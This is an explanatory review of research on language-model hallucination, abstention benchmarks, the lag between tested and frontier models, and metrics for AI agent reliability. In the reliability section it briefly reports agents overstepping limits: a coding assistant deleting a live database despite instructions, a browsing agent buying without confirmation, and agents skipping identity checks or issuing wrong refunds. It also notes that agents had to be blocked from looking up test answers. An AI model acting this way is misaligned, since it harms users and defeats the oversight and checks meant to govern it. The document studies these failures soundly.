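Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, so every model is wrong somewhere. They can also make every model wrong infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. This is always possible because an answer can be any string of text. The same argument works for a list of one model, so for any model there is some set of correct answers on which it fails.

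The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how often models err on ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues define the truth as a function that they construct specifically to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that facts about airline fares or medicines behave like that. The proof also assumes very little about language models except that they are computer programs, so it can't explain why one model hallucinates more than another.

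A model can have infinitely many possible failures that are extremely rare in practice. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but almost nobody asks one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Their theorem is also remote from practice, because it assumes nothing about the structure of language and may therefore need far more data than exists. It does show, however, that having infinitely many failures doesn't imply that failures are frequent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes that inference when it repeats the diagonal argument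 and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

Xu and colleagues' argument is stronger for problems that need too much computation. Listing every string of 50 letters in a two-letter alphabet means writing more than a quadrillion strings, which no language model can do in a practical amount of time. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computing power, which would include an invented refund policy. They also acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets information from an outside source, such as a database or search engine, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

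### Abstention and current hallucination rates

The main reply builds on the last of these concessions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point about real models, which can abstain when they are uncertain, though how often they do so has to be measured.

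*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Scores have since risen considerably. The table shows the accuracy and net scores that Artificial Analysis published for three models, with the oldest results first. The other columns are calculated from these by subtraction.

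| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the table probably understates the improvement. But when Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining more than half the time. Its net score of 67 was the highest of any model, but if each error subtracted nine points instead of one, its score would be about −29 (79 − 9 × 12), lower than that of a model that always abstained. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the prompt stated that penalty.

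Some models abstain far more readily. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 gave wrong answers in only 4% of the cases where they didn't give a right one. But they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, or their net scores would have been among the top three. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't require a large model or much knowledge, and it is a poor guide to usefulness unless accuracy is reported with it. These rates also come from hard recall questions, so they aren't error rates for everyday use.

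### Design faults that newer models work around

Another reply is that much of the evidence comes from older models. Song and colleagues cite many studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but they also report progress on some tasks. GPT-3 largely failed tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini passed many of the standard ones, although small changes to the tests could still cause errors. The interference results are from mid-2025, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than of how today's models perform.

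Counting letters is a useful test of this reply because the design fault is clear. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. Language models process tokens instead of letters, and this word might reach the network as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues report that it counts letters reliably.

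R1 also processes text as tokens, so it still had the design weakness, but writing out extra steps got around it. This workaround doesn't always work, since Song and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning models failed at counting. The example does show that a failure caused by a model's design isn't necessarily permanent.

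## The view that reported failures describe old models and weak set-ups

Some researchers think many conclusions about "AI" understate what the technology can do because they rest on models that newer ones had already surpassed, or on tests without reasoning, tools or good prompts. For example, DeepSeek's V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but R1, a reasoning model released less than a month later, counted them correctly. If a researcher had tested only V3 and published the claim that language models can't count letters after R1's release, the claim would already have been out of date.

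This view is right only if researchers are testing outdated or badly set-up systems, and if newer and better-equipped systems succeed where the tested ones failed. Several audits have checked the first condition by counting papers. The second can only be checked by rerunning the tests on those systems. Such reruns are much rarer than the audits, and their results are mixed.

### How far the tested models lag

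For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and reported a numerical result.

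To compare the models in these papers, they needed a scale that covers several years. A single benchmark won't do, because a test that is hard enough for a 2026 model gives a 2023 model almost nothing, and a test that suits the older model gives the newer one full marks. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In the theory's standard form,

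expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models have any meaning. Even these don't translate into a fixed number of percentage points. A ten-point difference can matter a great deal on a benchmark of middling difficulty and hardly at all on one that both models find easy.

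For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the index of the most capable model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap amounts to roughly ten months of progress. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

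The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers have moved to better models, but more slowly than developers have released them. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the model that most often performed best in a paper.

The size of the gap depends on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. The overall median falls to a similar 3.83 if we assume a year between testing and publication for the undated papers, and rises to 14.84 if we assume no delay.

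These numbers may mean that researchers often start with fairly current models and that most of the delay comes afterwards. But papers that state a date aren't typical. In medicine 28% of papers do so, compared with 5% in coding, and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. The lag itself is hard to doubt, since the median stayed above zero under every assumption about dates and on two other capability scales, but the figure of 10.45 is much less certain.

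### Age, tier and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. The first is age, the time between the release dates of the tested model and the best model available at the time of the test.

A tested model can be recent without being a leading one, because developers often sell a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one at the same time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger sibling that was already available and had been released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This median depends heavily on one release date, because nearly two-thirds of these papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and the dates in the data put the two exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives a release date for GPT-4 that is one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median to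 8.54. The comparison also leaves out papers whose model had no stronger sibling, so it measures how large the tier difference is when there is one but can't show how common it is.

The third part is that papers often leave out the settings they used. Of the papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was switched on. Among those with readable full text, 21.2% stated it somewhere. For models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had any. Only 1.2% of full texts gave every setting that applied. When a setting is missing, readers can't tell whether a failure was caused by the model or by the way it was run. A missing setting isn't necessarily a weak one, since a researcher may switch reasoning on and forget to mention it.

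Elicitation means the settings, prompts and tools that draw out a model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much it could matter by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They apply nine successive downgrades, including a weaker scaffold and no tools, and end at 9.9%. The example shows how small losses can compound, since nine losses of 10% each would leave only 39% of the original performance. But the 9.9% figure is a weak measurement, because only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those changes the model as well as the setting. The rest are estimates from related experiments.

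All of this would do little harm if authors limited their conclusions to the system they tested, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts (give or take about five percentage points) drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general. The odds of doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. These general conclusions can quickly become outdated. The claim that AI cannot read heart traces may be false within months, even if it was based on an accurate finding that GPT-4o mini without tools misread them.

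Fewer papers have all three faults. Gringras and Salahshoor could judge 8,921 papers in fields where they expected a human comparison. Of these, 8.9% had a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, and a general conclusion without any human performance for comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to count as the third fault.

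### Where the delay comes from

Peer review seems to account for the smaller part of the delay between a model's release and the publication of a study of it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measured the age of models, not their capability, in 1,845 publications that compared language models with one another or with some standard. Age here means how many days old the newest model in each publication was when the publication appeared online. A "successor" is a later model from the same developer or product line.

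| Year | Publications | Median model age (days) | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth (days) | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

The last column covers only publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model, 711 of them in 2026. The median age levelled off after 2024, but the share of overtaken models kept rising, as one would expect if developers release successors more often. Part of the early increase was inevitable because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a 2023 paper could hardly have tested a two-year-old chatbot. The way Gabashvili found papers also changed, with nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers coming from existing reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers from new searches.

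For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili also had the date the journal received the manuscript. The newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old by then, and publication took a median of 137 days more. Among the articles that appeared after a successor's release, 80.6% had reached the journal when the successor was already out. Faster peer review would therefore help only a little. It isn't clear what causes the delay before submission, which may come from choosing a model well after its release, running the study, writing, or earlier rejections by other journals.

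Preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, tested newer models, with a median age of 218 days at posting. When adjusted for the paper's year and source, the difference in model age between preprints and manuscripts submitted to journals was 109 days. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for the model tested.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), a smaller audit with similar findings, examined 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days. Thirty-five included a model family that already had a successor, and seven identified the exact version tested. Only three repeated any of their tests on a successor.

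Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim as the technology changes. A ranking of current models may be wrong after one new release. A finding about whether students trust a chatbot's feedback depends only partly on the model they used, so it may hold for years. Iacono therefore warns against discarding slower research. A study 500 days old can still be the best evidence about the system it examined, while a test from three weeks ago can mislead if its methods aren't reported. The practical advice is to state the model and date in conclusions, and to rerun a small set of revealing cases on a newer model when an important claim depends on current performance.

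### Whether the lag explains the failures

A finding from an old model isn't necessarily wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. They reran none of the evaluations, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model.

If researchers report failure mainly because they use outdated models, papers with unfavourable conclusions should lag further behind than papers with favourable ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this across 12,660 papers, allowing for field, year and journal, and found no statistically significant difference. The lag was 0.29 points smaller in unfavourable papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

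The sample is large enough for the result to count against the idea that critics in particular pick weak models. However, a language model assigned the favourable and unfavourable labels, and its agreement with human coders was slightly lower than the researchers had planned for. Labelling errors could hide a real difference. The test also can't show whether the literature as a whole is too pessimistic. If everyone tests models that are ten months old, the favourable papers may understate current performance as much as the unfavourable ones.

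The best model may also be the wrong standard, because many people use cheaper ones. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version that OpenAI released two weeks later, scores 143.6. That 15-point difference is larger than the median gap in the audit, and it puts a model from May 2026 at about the level of the best models from early 2025. For someone who uses the faster version, a test of a leading model from early 2025 might be a better guide than a test of the current leader. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to measure the gap against affordable models too, but they lacked past prices and did not run the analysis. Without figures on who uses which model, nobody can say how much of the lag would disappear if it were measured against the models people use.

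### Old failures on newer models

The direct evidence comes from reruns, and some of them support this view. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automatic search for questions that a model gets wrong. When the search was applied to successive OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of distinct clusters of failures fell from 16 to 5. The remaining failures were mostly in narrow scientific subjects. Because the method looks for weak points, these aren't error rates for ordinary use.

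Tools can matter even with a recent model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems that require long chains of exact steps ("OOD", or out of distribution, means unlike the training material). Without tools, both models still broke down as the chains grew longer, even with reasoning effort set to high. They were much steadier when they could write and run code. A test without tools would therefore show how the model performs alone but be a poor guide to the product that a programmer uses. The weakness also remains in these newer models, which matters wherever a task can't be done with code.

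Other reruns show that changing the set-up can make results better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their exam-style prompts required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally have asked a question first.

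*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 60 of the original cases, using four formats with the same medical facts. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
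|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text did worst here, though it should have done best if artificial tests make models look bad. But the low-rated advice was less alarming than the 50% figure makes it seem. The models typically told patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The graders scored that as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the answer key required D. In a separate experiment on a single asthma case, free text did better. Three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter at most six times in 25.

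These results don't show that newer models fixed the failure. ChatGPT Health was itself a 2026 product, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. The original 51.6% covers 16 versions of each of four emergency cases, while they ran only one version of each. ChatGPT Health had rated one of those four too low. With so few emergencies, and two of them versions of the same asthma case, the percentages could easily be different with other patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also note that the model gave a new answer in each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. There is good evidence that the results depend on format, but not for any general rate of dangerous advice, whether high or low.

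A reported failure can also shrink when the models stay the same. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, saw accuracy fall across 25 models, and questioned whether language models reason at all. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the main test on 20 of those models. The data set has 50 variants of each of 100 questions, and variants of the same question are not independent evidence. The new analysis accounted for this and found a statistically significant change in only eight models.

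The altered problems also contained larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic harder and accounted for four of the eight results. In five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. These findings seriously weaken a sweeping conclusion about reasoning, though a drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. The rerun used the older models, so it doesn't show how current ones would do.

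*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with chains of exceptions, for example to decide whether an insurance policy covers a claim. Several failures of leading models did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and test program, although no developer had announced a new version. An unannounced update is a plausible cause, but so is chance, because models vary from run to run and one early result in the project rested on just 11 scenarios. Either way, a model's name isn't enough to identify what a researcher tested.

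The clearest case of a failure that has persisted comes from programming. Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and fill it with malicious code. In a test of models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the package names from commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

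Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected almost 200,000 answers. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large disadvantage of open models had disappeared at this level. But none of the five did better than the best model from two years earlier. The newer rates also come from a stricter check that removed many false alarms, such as correct code in which a package goes by a different name. Before that correction, they ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%.

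A defender of the view could fairly object that this was a weak set-up too. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning and both Claude models without extended thinking, and two of the five models were small and cheap. None could search the registry for a name, and Churilov acknowledges that such a search might eliminate the problem. The experiment shows that two years of progress did not remove the error from models answering on their own. Another rerun would be needed to find out whether a leading model with reasoning and a registry search still makes it.

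## The view that reliability is separate from ability

The argument over old models and weak set-ups is mostly about how high the success rate is, but some researchers think even a high rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed, whether they cope with a reworded request, whether they can tell that they have failed, and how much damage they do when they fail. If developers can raise the average without improving any of these, researchers need to measure them separately.

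### What an average success rate hides

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, begins with three incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. An average success rate would count each incident as one failed task, the same as an answer in the wrong format.

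An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50% of attempts. One always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task.

| | Steady agent | Coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 50% | 96.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 50% | 3.1% |
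| Outcome consistency (formula below) | 1 | 0 |

Which agent is better depends on the use. An airline might prefer the steady agent, because it could learn which requests that agent handles and send the rest to staff. The coin-flip agent might grant a refund to one customer and refuse it to another with the same claim. A programmer with automatic tests might prefer the coin-flip agent, because it solves nearly every task at least once in five runs.

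### What engineers ask of a safety-critical system

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants don't rely on average performance. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time. Aircraft sensors have to work in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

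Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns in the standards of several industries and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents. Consistency means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness means coping with changed wording, data formats or faulty tools. Predictability means that the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks rules during legitimate work and how serious the consequences are. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

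Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't calculate that probability. They argue that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, that nobody can list in advance the tasks it will face, and that its operating conditions keep shifting as software and users change. They offer their measures as a practical start while the theory develops, and point out that software engineers also counted defects before they had formal models of reliability.

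They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

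The same team publishes the detailed scores in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Before the final round, the team blocked three ways agents could get the GAIA answers, including through websites that host copies of the test. In late November 2026 the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

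### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

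The corrected formula still scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs, because their results can agree by luck. The coin-flip agent would average 0.33 with three runs and 0.2 with five, and its average would approach zero only with many more runs.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA but 0.829 for customer service on Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on structured tasks and that open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong.

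Small differences on τ-bench mean little. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published percentages are consistent with three, or 78 attempts in all. If there were three, GPT-5.5 passed some runs and failed others on five of the 26 tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, did so on six, which gives the outcome consistency score of 0.795 on Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The improvement in outcome consistency between the two models would then come from a single task.

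Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions that an agent took on repeated runs. Every agent varied more in the order of its actions than in the kinds of action it chose. A varying order makes an agent's work harder to audit, even when the result is right.

One objection is that an agent can score well on reliability by always failing. In Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, for example, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, answered only 12.9% of questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest. Its accuracy on τ-bench was 20.5%, but Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists its overall reliability as 0.70.

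Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from success, so an agent that fails the same tasks every time can still score well on consistency. A limited system can be dependable within its limits, and a fixed set of failures is easier to debug and guard against than a shifting one. That is a good reason to report consistency alongside accuracy, but a consistency score alone doesn't show whether an agent is worth using.

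Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy but 0.55 at Claude 3 Haiku's 12.9%, because an agent that nearly always fails can't vary much in its outcomes. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

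### Robustness

To test robustness to rephrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. One GAIA example becomes "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The score is

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on rephrased tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% gets the same score, 0.9, as one whose rate falls from 20% to 18%, although the first now fails eight more tasks in a hundred and the second only two more.

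On GAIA the scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability there scored only 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the wording changed. GPT-4o may have caused some of these losses by dropping necessary details from its rewrites, since the only screening the paper describes removes formatting debris and very short texts. Newer models generally do somewhat better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 on GAIA and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, according to Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google.

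The researchers used similar ratios for two other kinds of change. They altered the format of data and tools, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and they made tools fail with timeouts and server errors. Most agents scored close to 1 on both. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical faults well but struggle with a change of wording.

The fault test may have been too easy. It triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults persist through all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use and call for benchmarks that generate more varied disruptions.

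### Predictability

After each task, the agent looks back over its record and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues chose this simple method because most users of commercial models can't see the internal probabilities. They sort the ratings into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of ratings in bin b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the share of successes in the bin, and c̄_b is its average confidence. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

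Calibration alone doesn't show which results to trust, so the researchers also measure discrimination. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which Rabanser and colleagues subtract from 1 so that higher is better:

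predictability = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table shows all three measures for an agent that succeeds on half its tasks.

| Stated confidence | Calibration score | Discrimination | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% on successes, 10% on failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
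| 100% on every task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent in the second row is the most useful, though not the best calibrated, because a user can accept its high-confidence results and check the rest.

Newer models tend to have better calibration scores, but their discrimination hasn't improved to match. The figures below come from Princeton HAL.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration score | Discrimination |
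|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scores much higher on calibration than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an agent with the same accuracy would score about as well by always stating 100% confidence. Such an agent's calibration score equals its accuracy, so the score rises whenever the agent solves more tasks, even if it is no better at judging its own work. On GAIA, the newer model's confidence was a worse guide than the older model's to which answers were right.

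GPT-5.5's improvement is more convincing because its calibration scores are well above its accuracy. Its discrimination also rose on τ-bench, though it fell slightly on GAIA. The τ-bench figure is based on only 16 failed attempts, so it is quite uncertain.

The predictability score also depends on accuracy. GPT-5.5's predictability score on τ-bench was 0.844. An equally accurate agent that stated 79.5% confidence on every task would score 0.837, but its confidence would not help the user choose which results to check.

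### Safety

For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each attempt and looks for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues then calculate

safety = 1 − (share of attempts with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An attempt's severity is that of its worst violation, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of attempts, with an average severity of 0.6, which gave it a safety score of 0.96.

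A rate of 6.4% across 78 attempts means five violations, and for those five to average 0.6, at least one must have been in the top band. This illustrates why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement. Averaging it with the other dimensions could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

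The newest models break rules much less often than Claude 3 Haiku, which did so in 64% of its τ-bench attempts. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. All these counts depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model that can make mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues want to add human checks.

A test of this size is also far too small to show that an agent meets the standards that inspired it. Even if an agent broke no rules in 78 independent attempts, its true violation rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level. Repeated attempts at the same 26 tasks provide less evidence than independent attempts would.

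### The overall score

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. There is no engineering reason for the weights to be equal, and changing them can change the ranking. On GAIA, one agent with an accuracy of 25.7% has an overall reliability of 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 0.79, because it is much more consistent. Without consistency in the average, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.88 to 0.83.

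Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are subjective. They advise users to focus on the individual measures that matter for their purpose, and to reweight or drop any that don't fit. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. The advice is sensible, but it makes the overall ranking much less important than its place at the top of a leaderboard suggests.

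The main finding is that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has climbed. On the tracker, average accuracy rises from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85. These scales aren't directly comparable, because even a very weak agent scores 0.69 on reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash closes about three-quarters of Claude 3 Haiku's gap to a perfect score in accuracy and about half of its gap in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

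Princeton HAL reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The GPT-5.5 comparison is presumably with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning, since plain GPT-5.2 scored only 0.72. Google's Flash models rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on the same benchmark, so progress differs between developers.

The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. They acknowledge both limits and plan to test widely used coding agents such as Claude Code. Until then, the differences between GAIA and τ-bench are a reason not to assume that an agent that is reliable on one kind of work will be reliable on another.

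A more basic objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Two agents with the same accuracy, anywhere between 0% and 100%, can still differ as much as the steady agent and the coin-flip agent.

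### Failures, conditions and exposure

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for more than a set of scores. They argue that a claim of reliability has meaning only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For example, an airline might define failure as a wrong refund or a missed identity check, and list the requests, tools and languages its agent has to handle. The evidence would come from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. If the airline later changed the model, the instructions or a tool, it would have to retest whatever the change affected.

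Their definition of failure is also stricter than a benchmark's. A correct answer that rests on invented premises counts as a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help has behaved reliably. τ-bench, by contrast, measures success only by the final state of the database.

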